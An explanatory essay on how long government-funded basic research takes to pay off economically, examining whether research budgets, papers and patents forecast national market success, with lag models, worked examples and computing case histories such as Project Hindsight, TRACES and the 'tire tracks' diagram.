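# How long government-funded basic research takes to pay off, and whether budgets, papers and patents forecast it

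## The argument and the measures it relies on

People do basic research to understand something, without a particular product in mind. Governments pay for a large part of it, and they usually defend the expense by pointing to the industries and cures that grew out of earlier work. Those benefits can take decades to arrive, which makes the policy hard to judge, because a country may notice no effect for years after it cuts or raises its research budget. Many economists and science-policy bodies therefore look to measures that change sooner, chiefly research budgets, scientific papers and patents. They believe these show how strong a country's future technology will be, while its present success in the market reflects research from a generation ago.

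### Who makes the argument, and how it runs

In November 1944 President Roosevelt asked Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the US government's wartime research office, what the country should do with its science in peacetime. Bush answered in *Science—the Endless Frontier* (1945) that basic research is "the pacemaker of technological progress" and that it builds up what he called scientific capital, the knowledge that practical applications later draw on. He argued, for example, that doctors could make striking advances during the war only because scientists had built up a backlog of results in the years before. Five years after his report, Congress created the National Science Foundation, now one of the main federal funders of university research.

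The US National Academies, which advise the federal government on science, applied the argument to computing in the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of federal support for the field. The report traces the case for public money back to Bush and points to the "often long time lags" between the first funding of research and its use in commercial products.

The most explicit recent version of the argument is in *Reclaiming the Future*, a paper by Aiken, Jensen and colleagues (2025) for the Computing Research Association, a US body that speaks for computing researchers. They write that computing research has lead times of "years or decades", and that today's investments will have their greatest impact in 20 to 30 years. By their account, China overtook the United States in highly cited computer science papers a decade ago and files twice as many patent applications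 a year, yet American firms still dominate most of the information technology market. They attribute this to the delay between research and its payoff, arguing that the American position in artificial intelligence comes from research of the 1980s and 1990s and that the market does not yet reflect what has happened since.

Written out in steps, the argument looks like this:

1. Research gives a country capability, meaning new ideas and people who know how to use them.
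2. Capability turns into products and higher productivity only after a long delay.
3. So a country's success in the market today reflects research from decades ago.
4. Research budgets, papers and patents measure the capability that a country is building now.
5. So the country that leads in budgets, papers and patents today will lead in the market later.

The argument has two conclusions, which people often confuse. The first, at step 3, is that returns come late, and it follows from steps 1 and 2. The second, at step 5, is that research predicts who will get those returns. This requires the further assumption that the benefits of research stay mostly in the country that did it.

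### What the terms mean

A research input is anything that goes into research, such as money, researchers or equipment. A research output is what the research directly produces, such as papers, patents, software and trained people. Economic outcomes come later, in the wider economy, and include products, revenue, market share and productivity. Patents are outputs, though they can look like outcomes because they have owners and sometimes prices. *Translation to Impact* (2026), a report from the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation, notes that an individual patent may go unused and never realise its value.

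A leading indicator changes before the thing one wants to forecast, while a lagging indicator changes after the thing it reflects. For example, the number of babies born in a town this year is a leading indicator of how many children will start school there in five years. The size of this year's starting class is a lagging indicator of births, since it reflects how many babies the town had five years ago. If births halve, the school will still look healthy for another five years. Aiken and colleagues see American technology in roughly the same way.

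Statisticians in most rich countries define basic research using the wording of the *Frascati Manual* (2015), the OECD's handbook on measuring research. It counts work as basic research when the main aim is to learn what underlies the things we observe, "without any particular application or use in view". Applied research has a practical aim, and experimental development uses existing knowledge to make new products or processes. *Glossary:Basic research* (2021), from the European Union's statistical office, Eurostat, adds that the results of basic research have no direct or immediate commercial benefits. Bush had written much the same: research "ceases to be basic if immediate results are expected on short-term support". Some delay before basic research pays off is therefore part of the definition. The open question is how long the delay lasts, and whether delays of decades are typical or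 just the ones people remember.

### Who pays for basic research in the United States

The United States spent $937 billion on research and development in 2023, including $138 billion (15%) on basic research, according to NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026). NCSES, the federal office that compiles these statistics, estimates the 2024 total at $993 billion.

The federal government's share of basic research funding fell from 58% in 2000 to 40% in 2024, while businesses' share rose from 19% to 34% (National Science Board, *The U.S. Science and Engineering Enterprise in a Changing World*, 2026). Universities carried out 48% of basic research in 2024 and businesses 32% (National Science Board, *Science and Engineering Indicators*, 2026). Businesses do a larger share of the work that is closer to a product. They carried out 91% of experimental development and 65% of applied research,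 a figure that NCSES (2026) corrected in June.

Together, these numbers mean that federal money for basic research is only about 6% of what the country spends on research and development. In the argument, that 6% plays a very large role. The figures are also less certain than they look, because they depend on how organisations classify their own spending. In the 2023 business survey, some companies removed expenses that did not meet the definition of research and development, and NCSES reports that this lowered the national total by a meaningful amount.

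The shift towards business funding has led some people to doubt that Bush's picture still applies. *A New Endless Frontier*, by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy group (SCSP, 2026), describes his premise as "government funds, universities discover and industry applies", and calls it gone because industry now holds the frontier tools. "Gone" seems too strong, since the federal government is still the largest funder of basic research and universities still do the largest share of it. But if the arrangement is changing, delays from the period when it held may be a poor guide to future ones.

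### Why late returns do not settle who gains

To show that returns come late, one needs to know when the research happened and when the product or revenue appeared. Showing that research predicts who gains requires comparing countries, or following an idea from where it arose to where somebody made money from it. A country could wait 30 years for the benefits of its research and then see them go abroad. In the school example, this is like all the babies reaching the age of five on schedule, but half the families having moved to the next town. Economists use the term "spillover" for a benefit that goes to someone other than those who paid for the research or did it.

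Bush himself gave an example of a country that did well out of research it had not done. In the nineteenth century, he wrote, American mechanical ingenuity built largely on the discoveries of European scientists. In the summary of his report, he said the United States could no longer depend on Europe as a major source of scientific capital. He also warned that a nation which depends on others for basic knowledge will be slow in its industrial progress and weak in world trade. Perhaps he was right about 1945, but he asserted the change more than he demonstrated it.

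In a later case, Alan Turing worked out the theory of a universal computer in Cambridge before the Second World War, British engineers built electronic machines that broke German codes during it, and British universities built research computers afterward. The National Research Council says that concepts from this work later found significant use in American products. It attributes the American lead partly to the state of Britain's economy after the war, and partly to firms such as IBM that moved fast and to banks and insurers that were ready to buy. It also cites an estimate that research makes up less than a fifth of the cost of developing and introducing a new product, so a country could gain an advantage in the other stages. The case is not clear-cut, because the US government was also spending heavily on computer research and buying the machines, so American firms had plenty of public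 research at home to draw on.

The 2025 paper does not clearly separate the two claims. Aiken and colleagues call budgets, papers and patents leading indicators of "research prowess". Taken literally, that is fairly safe, because a country that spends more on research will probably get better at research. Two sentences later they warn that if competitors invest and the United States does not, it will be "ceding the future to them". That is a prediction about who gains, so it needs the extra premise.

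China leads in papers and patents while the United States dominates the market. This would be expected if research predicts market success with a long delay, but also if papers and patents do not predict market success at all. Both explanations will fit the facts for the next 20 or 30 years, so only older history can separate them. People still read new figures as forecasts. In *U.S. Strengths in Science Persist, But China's Momentum Is Growing*, an article for an association of American universities, Agarwal (2026) reports that China passed the United States in total research and development spending in 2024, by $1.028 trillion to $1.009 trillion, and leads in number of papers, while American authors keep an edge in highly cited ones. She concludes that existing American advantages may erode without a comparable national commitment, but the figures alone are not enough to determine whether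 they will.

### Why "the lag" has no single value

A lag is the time between two events, and it means little unless both are specified. The process leading from research to national wealth has many stages, and a study can measure the lag from any stage to any later one. The dates below are invented.

| Stage | Years since the grant |
|---|---|
| Grant | 0 |
| First paper | 3 |
| Patent that cites the paper | 7 |
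| First product | 12 |
| Billion-dollar industry | 22 |
| Visible effect on national productivity | 30 |

In the table, the same piece of research has a lag of 4 years from paper to patent, 12 from grant to first product, 10 from first product to billion-dollar industry, and 30 from grant to national productivity. All four figures are correct because they measure different intervals. Real histories are less orderly than the table. Some products are never patented, and ideas also move from industry to research, as when a problem in a factory sends researchers back to the laboratory.

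The last stage is the hardest to put a date on. Economists usually look for it in total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. If a country's output grows by 3% in a year and its labour and capital together grow by 2%, total factor productivity has grown by about 1%. Better technology can cause such growth, but so can better management, and economists cannot trace it to a particular grant from 30 years earlier from the figure alone.

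According to *How long does biomedical research take?*, three separate studies put the lag between medical research and clinical practice at 17 years. They measured different, though overlapping, parts of the process, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, looked for every study that quantified delays in health research. They found 23 but could compare few of them, because the studies measured different things at different points in time.

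The National Science Board cites an estimate that research and development pays off for the economy after a likely delay of 3 to 6 years, while Aiken and colleagues give 20 to 30 years. These figures are not directly comparable. The shorter one is an average for all research and development, two-thirds of which is development work close to the market, and the Board adds that basic research takes longer and is less certain. The longer one is the time to greatest impact, which can come well after the first returns.

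Even when the start and end events are fixed, the lag between them can vary. Bush observed that the benefits of basic research reach industries at different speeds, and that some small firms never receive any. He also thought governments could shorten the lag, and wrote that wartime coordination took penicillin from an early laboratory stage to large-scale production in a fraction of the time it would otherwise have needed.

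### Truncation and selection on success

Truncation occurs when a study's data end before the slow cases have appeared. Suppose a ministry awards five grants in 2000, and each leads to a product, after 5, 8, 12, 20 and 30 years. The average lag is 15 years. An economist who collects the data in 2015 cannot observe a lag longer than 15 years, so she will find only three products, with an average lag of about 8 years, and may well conclude that the other two grants failed.

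One remedy is to leave out cases that are too recent to judge. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions* does this for medical treatments by counting only those first tested in animals more than 10 years earlier. Of these 281 treatments, half had reached some kind of human study and 5% had won regulatory approval. Both shares were slightly lower when the analysis included newer treatments, as expected if some of those were still in development. Ten years is still short by the standards of the computing argument.

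Selection on success means studying only research that paid off. For example, a ministry might spend $1 million on each of 100 projects, five of which lead to products that earn $10 million each, while the rest lead to nothing. The ministry would have spent $100 million to earn $50 million. A historian who started from the five products and worked backwards would find public research behind every one and a tenfold return on the money spent on them, but would never come across the other 95 projects.

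The invented success rate of 5% is close to a real one. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* describes a study that followed 101 papers forward from their publication in leading basic-science journals between 1979 and 1983. All of them clearly promised a major clinical application. By 2003, researchers had tested 27 of the technologies in published randomised trials, and 19 had at least one positive result. Five were in licensed clinical use when the article appeared, and one was in wide use. A random sample of basic research would probably do worse over the same period, because these papers came from top journals and were expected to lead to a use.

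None of this refutes Bush, who wrote that useful discoveries would come from "some fraction of the undertakings" and that nobody could predict which. A large enough success can pay for many failures. But we can't tell whether it has without counting the failures, and histories of famous technologies rarely include that count.

The choice of case can also bias conclusions about who deserves credit. The National Research Council warns of this in its own method, comparing telephone networks with data networks. Its history of the internet shows the role of federal research funding. A history of the telephone would give more weight to patents and to the regulated monopoly that let AT&T fund research at Bell Laboratories through a charge on its customers' bills.

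## Why the delay arises, and how economists model it

Researchers usually publish within a few years of getting a grant, so when the payoff takes decades, most of the delay comes after publication.

### Where the years go

A result may have no use until somebody invents the other things it needs. Frederick Sanger had worked out the chemical sequence of insulin by 1955, but nobody could make bacteria produce it without ways to cut and join DNA, which biologists developed in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Bacteria first made human insulin in 1978, and US regulators approved the product in 1982, 27 years after Sanger's result. Cole Donovan, a former White House science official who now works for the campaign group Stand Up for Science, traces this method to research on how cells reproduce (*OSTP Vision for Science is a 'Golden Age' for Corporations*, 2026). A product that needs several further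 inventions has to wait for the slowest one, so if it needs three and each takes five years on average, the last will take about nine.

Researchers also know things that they never write down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. *The TEA Set* (1974) reports that none had succeeded using written sources alone, without contact with people who already knew how. Training such people is slow, and an American science doctorate takes about six years. Donovan cites university figures showing that US doctoral programmes admitted 13% fewer domestic students in 2026 than in 2025, although domestic applications rose, and 17% fewer foreign students. Employers would therefore start to notice the missing graduates in about 2032. Some of those students will study abroad or apply again, so the eventual loss may be smaller.

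Companies have to learn to use science before they can earn anything from it. The economist Nathan Rosenberg argued in *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* (1990) that the best way for a firm to keep up with a research community may be to take part in it. If he's right, a company with no researchers must hire people who understand the field before it can turn a published result into a product. Customers may then take years to adopt that product.

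Finally, nobody can tell in advance which results will matter. Charles Townes, one of the inventors of the laser, recalled that the patent department at Bell Laboratories at first saw no point in patenting it, because light had never been important in communications. Lasers now send most long-distance telephone and internet traffic through glass fibres. A result can sit unused for years until someone with the right problem comes across it. This uncertainty also makes it hard to decide which research to cut. In *Why it pays to fund the wrong research* (2026), the journalist Reed Albergotti asks how officials can know which research lacks merit.

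More money can shorten some of these waits, for example by paying for work on a missing invention. It can pay to train more people, but it can't shorten each person's training much.

### Why governments pay

A company decides whether to fund research based on what it will earn rather than the total benefit to society. If a project costs $10 million and produces $30 million in benefits, but the company can capture only $8 million of them, it will turn the project down and society will miss a net gain of $20 million.

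The economist Richard Nelson argued in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) that basic research is especially prone to this problem because its results are hard to predict and often turn out to be useful in another industry. He expected companies with many product lines to do more of it, since they are more likely to have a use for a surprising result.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave three reasons why markets invest too little in research:

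- **Research is risky.** A farmer can insure against bad weather, but it is hard to insure a researcher against failure, because the insurance would weaken the incentive to succeed.
- **Inventors capture only part of the value.** A buyer can't judge an idea without seeing it, and after seeing it has less reason to pay.
- **Many people can use the same idea at little extra cost.** A company that charges for the idea will therefore keep away some people who would have benefited.

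He added that "this underinvestment will be greater for more basic research".

A long delay makes this worse. Patents generally last 20 years from filing, so a company whose discovery takes 25 years to pay off will have lost its protection by then. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wants to change much of the American research system but accepts this part of the case for public money. In *Science: A New Golden Age*, Kratsios (2026) writes that research with "slow, diffuse returns" may not attract private capital, and that no investor in the mid-twentieth century would have paid for particle accelerators.

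Businesses nevertheless fund about a third of American basic research. This is consistent with Arrow, who predicted too little private research rather than none. Rosenberg's point about keeping up with the field explains some of this funding.

The Cato Institute (2020), a libertarian think tank, is more skeptical of the case for public funding. It traces Bush's argument to Francis Bacon in 1605 and says Bush feared losing the large corps of government-funded scientists he had recruited during the war. That fear may explain why he wrote his report, but it doesn't show whether his argument was right.

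Nelson and Arrow's reasoning complicates forecasting, because benefits that escape the company doing the research may also escape the country, unless knowledge spreads more easily between firms at home than across borders.

### The research capital stock

Economists often treat past research spending as a kind of capital, much like the machines a factory has bought over the years. In the simplest version, a fixed share of the old stock becomes obsolete every year:

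K(t) = R(t) + (1 − δ) × K(t − 1)

K(t) is the research capital stock in year t, R(t) is that year's research spending, adjusted for inflation, and δ is the depreciation rate. If δ is 10%, $100 of research counts as $100 this year, $90 next year and about $35 after ten years. Official models use different rates.

This formula has an obvious problem. It gives research its greatest effect in the year when somebody pays for it, which can't be right if basic research takes decades to pay off. The usual solution is to give each past year a weight of its own:

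K(t) = w(0) × R(t) + w(1) × R(t − 1) + w(2) × R(t − 2) + … + w(n) × R(t − n)

Here w(s) is the weight on spending from s years ago, and n is the age of the oldest spending that still counts. The full set of weights is called the lag profile. The simple formula is the special case where the weights are 1, (1 − δ), (1 − δ)² and so on. For basic research, the weights should start close to zero, rise as people find uses for the results, and fall as newer knowledge replaces the old. Economists try to estimate the weights from national statistics.

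A common way to connect the stock to the economy is:

A(t) = c × K(t)^β × F(t)^γ

A(t) is total factor productivity, F(t) is the research capital of other countries, and c stands for everything else that affects productivity. If the domestic stock grows by 1%, productivity grows by about β percent, and γ is the corresponding percentage for the foreign stock. Whether returns come late depends on the weights w(s), while whether research predicts who will get those returns depends heavily on how large β is compared with γ.

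### Two countries swap budgets

Suppose country A has always spent $100 billion a year on research and country B $50 billion. In year 0 they permanently swap research budgets. The following lag profile is invented, but it has the right general shape.

| Age of the spending | Weight on each year | Weight of the whole period |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 years | 0% | 0% |
| 5–9 years | 2% | 10% |
| 10–14 years | 4% | 20% |
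| 15–19 years | 6% | 30% |
| 20–24 years | 5% | 25% |
| 25–29 years | 3% | 15% |

In year 9, spending since the swap carries only 10% of the weight. Country A's stock is therefore 90% of $100 billion plus 10% of $50 billion, or $95 billion. The same calculation for other years gives:

| Year | A's stock ($ billion) | B's stock ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 9 | 95 | 55 |
| 14 | 85 | 65 |
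| 17 | 76 | 74 |
| 18 | 73 | 77 |
| 29 | 50 | 100 |

If market share follows the research stock, B overtakes A in year 18. Until then, anyone judging by market share would conclude that A was ahead, even though B was spending twice as much on research the whole time.

The crossover comes when spending since the swap carries more than half the weight. The size of the budgets makes no difference in a straight swap, so the crossover would still come in year 18 if the countries had started at $51 billion and $49 billion. But the timing depends heavily on the lag profile. With the simple formula and 10% depreciation, B would take the lead in year 6.

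So far, each country benefits only from its own research. Suppose instead that each can also use 80% of the other's stock. By year 29, B can use $140 billion of research (its own 100 plus 40 from A) and A can use $130 billion (its own 50 plus 80 from B). B still takes the lead in year 18, so the delay is unchanged, but twice the budget now gives it an advantage of only 8%. A larger home market or better-run companies could easily outweigh that, which makes the budget a much worse forecast of who wins.

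### What a late benefit is worth

The delay also affects whether research is worth paying for. A government could use a dollar today for something that pays off sooner, so economists discount later benefits:

present value = B ÷ (1 + r)^n

A benefit B that arrives after n years is worth B/(1 + r)^n today, where r is the yearly discount rate. Say a dollar of research produces a benefit of $5 after 25 years. At a discount rate of 3%, that benefit is worth $2.39 today, so the dollar was well spent. At 7% it is worth $0.92, so the government would have done better to use the dollar elsewhere.

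At the 7% rate, the break-even lag is just under 24 years. The same $5 is worth $1.29 if it arrives after 20 years and $0.66 if it arrives after 30. A project with this payoff could therefore be either a decent investment or a poor one within the 20 to 30 years that Aiken and colleagues give for computing research to have its greatest impact. At 3%, the break-even lag is 54 years, and the difference between 20 and 30 years matters much less.

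Real benefits arrive gradually. If the $5 is spread out according to the lag profile in the example above, its present value is $3.01 at a 3% discount rate and $1.64 at 7%. A study that reports only the date of greatest impact leaves out the earlier returns, which are discounted less, and so makes research look like a worse investment than it is.

### The objection that innovation is not a pipeline

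The formulas above start with research and end with its effects on the economy. Critics call this the linear model, or the pipeline, in which basic research leads to applied research, then to development, and then to products.

In *An Overview of Innovation* (1986), the engineer Stephen Kline and the economist Nathan Rosenberg criticized the linear model, in which innovation begins with research and proceeds through development to production and marketing. They argued that innovation usually starts with a design for something people might want. Engineers draw on what they already know, and turn to research when existing knowledge isn't enough. They return to earlier stages when problems come up in testing, in production or with customers.

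Technology often comes before the science that explains it. Engineers had been building steam engines for more than a century when Sadi Carnot, who wanted to understand them, published his theory of their efficiency in 1824. Even Nelson, who argued for funding basic research in 1959, didn't think that invention simply follows from science. In a survey from the same year, *The Economics of Invention* (Nelson, 1959), he wrote that the prospect of profit strongly motivates inventors. In his account, scientific knowledge changes what an invention costs, and so whether it is worth attempting.

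This gives defenders of public research a fairly good reply, which is that science can make a product cheaper or better even if the product didn't begin in a university. Rudolf Diesel, for example, drew on Carnot's theory when he designed his engine in the 1890s. Nelson (2003), in *The Market Economy, and the Scientific Commons*, adds that innovation by companies often depends on the strength of the science they can draw on, which public funding largely produces.

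The objection is a more serious problem for the statistics. Kratsios's report revives the political scientist Donald Stokes's point that research can aim at both understanding and use. Stokes named this kind of work after Louis Pasteur, whose studies included why wine spoils. The usual definition of basic research excludes work with a particular application in view, so it fits such research badly, and two countries could do the same work but report different amounts of basic research.

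### Kratsios and Donovan

Kratsios argues that the linear model was a simplification even in 1945 and that discovery now moves back and forth between fundamental and applied work. He says many federal programmes still assume that universities do basic research and industry does development. He discussed the subject again in a *New York Times* interview with the economist Tyler Cowen in October 2026. According to Donovan, Kratsios said that under the current American model, the government funds basic research at universities so that companies can commercialise it.

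In *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?*, Donovan (2026) replied in November that the United States never really worked that way. When federal research spending peaked in the late 1960s, most of it went to development. Federal agencies also did research for public purposes, such as making maps and helping farmers through droughts. He writes that even now, 74% of the research and development in the government's own laboratories is experimental development, and less than 10% is basic research.

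He is right about federal spending as a whole, but the laboratory figures don't settle the argument because they leave out federal funding for universities, which do almost half of the country's basic research. Kratsios's description seems reasonable for university research, and he has used a similar one himself. Fortune (2025) quotes him praising universities for "driving early stage basic research" and calling for stronger links with the people who can commercialise it.

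Donovan's figures show why a country's total research budget is a poor forecast of its economic future. Much of the federal money goes to developing weapons, and he says defence research tends to do little for long-term productivity. A country could therefore raise its research budget sharply without adding much to the knowledge its companies will use in 20 years.

The two men also disagree about whether science is slowing down. Kratsios's report says drug approvals have stayed flat despite large increases in biomedical funding since the 1990s. Donovan thinks the evidence for a slowdown is weak, and adds that any slowdown has happened while the private sector was funding about three-quarters of research. Neither point is decisive, because this year's approvals partly reflect research from decades ago.

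They agree on more than their tone suggests. Donovan accepts that businesses mostly fund research close to their own interests, including early-stage work in AI and quantum computing. He doubts that they would have paid someone to study the venom of the Gila monster, a lizard, before anybody knew it could help with obesity. His example slightly simplifies the history. The venom led directly to a diabetes drug, approved in 2005, while the best-known obesity drugs imitate a human hormone that acts on the same receptor as that drug. The example still supports his point, because no company could have planned on that result.

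Kratsios has taken both sides on whether research spending forecasts scientific impact. In *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the National Academy of Sciences* (2025), he said that total dollars spent had not been "a proxy for scientific impact". Yet his 2026 report treats China's rise to roughly equal research spending, by some measures, as a warning that America could lose its lead. If spending is a poor guide to impact, the Chinese figures should worry him less. The report is more careful where it says that "scientific leadership alone does not guarantee national strength or economic vitality".

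### If the flow runs both ways

Even if the critics of the pipeline are right that ideas also travel from technology to science, research still takes time to pay off. Biologists could not make insulin in bacteria until they had the tools, and doctoral students need years of training. But the criticism makes it harder to say when the delay began. One could measure the diesel engine's lag from Carnot's theory in 1824 or from the steam engines that led him to it, and the two results would differ by more than a century.

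The case for public funding also holds, since knowledge can benefit people who didn't pay for it whether it began in a laboratory or a factory. Who will gain is less certain. If factories supply many of the questions and much of the skill, a country that loses its manufacturing may also lose some of its ability to use its own science, and its budget for basic research would not show that loss.

Market success also increases research spending. American companies spend around $700 billion a year on research and development, and established firms pay for much of it out of sales of existing products. A country that did well in the market ten years ago will therefore tend to have a large research budget today. A study that finds high research spending followed by high market share may only have found that successful countries tend to stay successful for a while. Public spending on basic research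 is less exposed to this problem, but rich countries can afford more of that as well.

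## Case histories of the computing industry

The most direct way to measure a lag is to start with a finished product, find the research that went into it, and compare the dates. Two US government agencies tried this in the 1960s and reached nearly opposite conclusions about basic research.

### Hindsight and TRACES

The Defense Department started Project Hindsight to find out whether its research spending had led to better weapons. According to the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project Hindsight Final Report* (1969), teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 weapons and other military equipment, including nuclear missiles, torpedoes, a howitzer and a transport aircraft. They generally compared each with an older system that did roughly the same job. They then used documents and interviews to trace each improvement back to the people who first had the idea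 and tested it. They called each such step an event.

The teams described 710 events and classified 91% of them as technology and 9% as science. Undirected science, meaning research not assigned to solve a particular problem, made up 0.3%, or about two events. A better howitzer drew on five to seven events, while the upgrade from the Minuteman I missile to the Minuteman II drew on about 50.

This result was awkward for anyone who wanted the government to fund undirected research. Scientists criticised the study. Physics Today's *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study* reported at the time that federal officials had begun to consider a similar investigation of basic research.

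The National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES, traced five civilian innovations back to their origins: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memories) and matrix isolation (a way of freezing unstable molecules to study them). The researchers sorted events into non-mission research (done for the sake of understanding), mission-oriented research, and development. Their history of ferrites starts with crystal chemistry in 1895 and ends with the first commercial use in computers in the early 1950s.

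| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | Defense Department | National Science Foundation |
| Cases | 20 military systems | 5 civilian innovations |
| How far back it looked | To about 1945, or 1935 for some science | To the 1850s |
| Main result | 9% of events were science | About 70% of events were non-mission research |

### How far back to look

Much of the disagreement comes from the different time windows. If an older weapon had already used a cruder version of some technology, Hindsight's teams traced the technology back only to that weapon's development. Otherwise they went back to about 1945. This left out all the science that the old and new weapons had in common. The engineers relied on Newton's laws and Ohm's law, for example, but neither could count as an event. Fewer than 16% of the technology events drew on science from after 1935. The rest applied nineteenth-century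 theory, came from practical experiments, or needed no scientific explanation.

The TRACES figures allow a rough estimate of how much the window matters. In TRACES, 70% of the non-mission research events had already happened 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones. If 70 out of 100 events were non-mission research, a 20-year window would include only 21 of those 70. It would include at least 19 of the other 30, and perhaps nearly all of them, since development work tends to come late. The non-mission share would therefore fall from 70% to between 41% and 53%.

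So the shorter window would have hidden most of the basic research in TRACES but still left far more than 9%. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of cases. Hindsight studied improvements to existing kinds of weapon, while TRACES studied new things, and a new kind of product is likely to need more new science than an improved version of an existing weapon. The two studies also sorted research differently. Hindsight counted work on a new material as technology, but TRACES could count it as non-mission research if the researchers had no application in mind.

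Hindsight also gave every event the same weight, so an advance in transistors counted as much as an advance in welding aluminium. Its teams found only two cases in which recent science had given engineers a fundamentally different way of doing something: the transistor and related electronics, and a type of battery. Judged by the size of the payoff, the transistor alone may outweigh most of the other 700 or so events.

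Neither agency was neutral. *Project Hindsight Versus Traces* (Lane, 2023) calls the National Science Foundation's studies "very unscientific" and argues that the agency used them to discredit Hindsight. The Defense Department was more careful about its own results than some of its critics were. Its Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering wrote that Hindsight had not examined the role of basic science comprehensively, and that nobody should read its findings as a rejection of fundamental research. The Office suggested that one major payoff of undirected research comes through education, because engineers learn older science as students and use it throughout their careers.

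Hindsight estimated that basic research aimed at a specific problem reached weapon development about nine years after someone had the idea, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. Twenty years is close to the longest lag the study could have found, so the true lag for undirected research may well be longer.

### The tire tracks diagram

The best-known history of computing research is a chart in a 1995 report by a National Research Council committee. Its lines run from early research to large industries, and people nicknamed it "tire tracks" because of how the lines look. Congress had asked the Council in the early 1990s to review a federal programme in supercomputing and networking, and the report was the result. Later committees redrew the chart in 2003, 2012 and 2020.

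The National Academies' *Universities, Industry, and Government*, a chapter of the 2012 edition, explains how to read the chart. Each field has a red line for university research, most of it federally funded, and a blue line for industry research, some of it also federally funded. A dashed black line begins when significant products come out. A green line begins when an industry passes $1 billion in annual revenue, and a thick green line marks a multibillion-dollar market. The lag from research to a billion-dollar industry is the distance from the start of the red or blue line to the start of the green one.

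Arrows between the lines represent ideas, technologies and people moving in both directions. For example, Microsoft sold its Kinect motion sensor for video games, and university researchers then used it in their own work.

The committees chose the examples themselves. The latest committee writes in the National Academies' *Information Technology Innovation* (2020) that it picked developments that were significant and representative of the links between universities and companies. It calls the diagram incomplete and says that charting every important contribution would be nearly impossible. It also says that many of the examples in the 2020 version are new, and that the reports before 2012 did not preserve documentation of the developments behind the arrows. Without that documentation, it is hard to check how the 1995 committee arrived at its dates.

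The end point has changed over the years, and so has what the committees wrote about the lag:

| Edition | What the lines lead to | What the committee wrote about the lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Billion-dollar businesses | At least 10 years, and more often 15 |
| 2003 | Billion-dollar businesses, in more fields | Long and unpredictable |
| 2012 | Billion-dollar and multibillion-dollar industries, with named companies | Often decades |
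| 2020 | Products, companies, and industries outside computing | Varies widely, and can run to decades |

In the 2020 edition, green lines stand for products and services, including some free software, whether or not they earn a billion dollars. The diagram also includes companies that use computing but mainly sell something else. The companies it lists had a combined revenue of about $2.3 trillion in 2019, more than half of it from firms such as Walmart, Ford and the health insurer Anthem. Computing has probably made Walmart more efficient, but Walmart would still sell groceries without it, so its $514 billion in revenue is a very poor measure of what computing research was worth.

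### Why the lag grew longer

The 1995 committee found that a major new idea usually took 10 to 15 years to go from first research to commercial success. In 2012, the National Academies' *Key Lessons About the Nature of Research in Information Technology* described the time from first concept to successful market as "often measured in decades". The National Academies were more cautious in 2020, writing that the time from basic research to commercial impact varies widely and that it is hard to predict which research will pay off quickly. Some ideas grow fast when investors are ready to fund them, while others take decades.

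Truncation is a likely reason for the change. The federal government began to fund computing research on a large scale in the early 1960s, so in 1995 even the oldest projects were about 35 years old. An idea that needed 40 years to create an industry could not have appeared in the first diagram. The 2020 committee had 25 more years to see slow cases succeed.

Some of these slow cases are fields that stalled and later recovered, which the 2020 committee calls resurgence. Neural networks are the best-known example. Another is formal methods, which use mathematics to check that software does what it should. Researchers had worked on them for years before better tools and fear of cyberattacks led more people to use them.

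Aiken and colleagues estimate that research takes 20 to 30 years to have its greatest impact, while the 1995 estimate of 10 to 15 years is for commercial success, so both could be right about the same piece of research.

### Five cases with two start dates

Even for a single technology, people can reasonably disagree about when the research began. The table below gives two possible start dates and one end date for each of five cases.

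| Case | Earlier start | Later start | Outcome | Lag from earlier start | Lag from later start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packet networks | ARPANET links its first computers (1969) | ARPANET adopts TCP/IP (1983) | Commercial internet (1995) | 26 years | 12 years |
| Relational databases | Edgar Codd's paper at IBM (1970) | Ingres project at Berkeley (1973) | Oracle's first product (1979) | 9 years | 6 years |
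| Virtual machines | IBM's CP-40 project (1964) | Stanford's Disco paper (1997) | VMware's first product (1999) | 35 years | 2 years |
| Computer graphics | Ivan Sutherland's thesis (1963) | Edwin Catmull's thesis (1974) | *Toy Story* (1995) | 32 years | 21 years |
| Web browsers | Tim Berners-Lee's proposal for the web (1989) | Mosaic browser (1993) | Netscape Navigator (1994) | 5 years | 1 year |

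The average lag across the five cases is about 21 years from the earlier start dates and about 8 years from the later ones, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of start date. Five hand-picked cases can't establish a typical lag.

**Packet networks.** The ARPANET, a Defense Department project, let researchers use computers at other sites. It sent data in small packets that could share lines. According to the National Academies, it connected three universities and a research institute in 1969. TCP/IP, the rules the internet still uses to send data, became the standard in 1983. The National Science Foundation started a national research network in 1986, began handing its backbone over to companies in 1989, and finished by 1995.

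The lag is 26 years if counted from 1969, which fits the claim of 20 to 30 years, but 12 years if counted from 1983, which fits the claim of 10 to 15. Policy also caused part of the delay, because the National Science Foundation did not allow purely commercial traffic on its network for several years. A different rule might have brought about the commercial internet sooner with the same research.

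**Relational databases.** Before Codd's work, programmers usually had to tell a computer how to find each piece of data. Codd proposed storing data in tables, so that people could specify what data they wanted and the computer would work out how to find it. IBM built a test version called System R, but the company already sold a successful database of an older kind and was slow to release a relational one.

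According to the National Academies, research at the University of California, Berkeley, funded by the National Science Foundation, then made the technology ready for several start-ups to sell. This is right about Ingres, the Berkeley project, but it omits that Oracle's founders worked largely from papers IBM had published and had a product on sale before the company that grew out of Ingres did. The government helped Oracle as a customer, since the Central Intelligence Agency was one of its early buyers.

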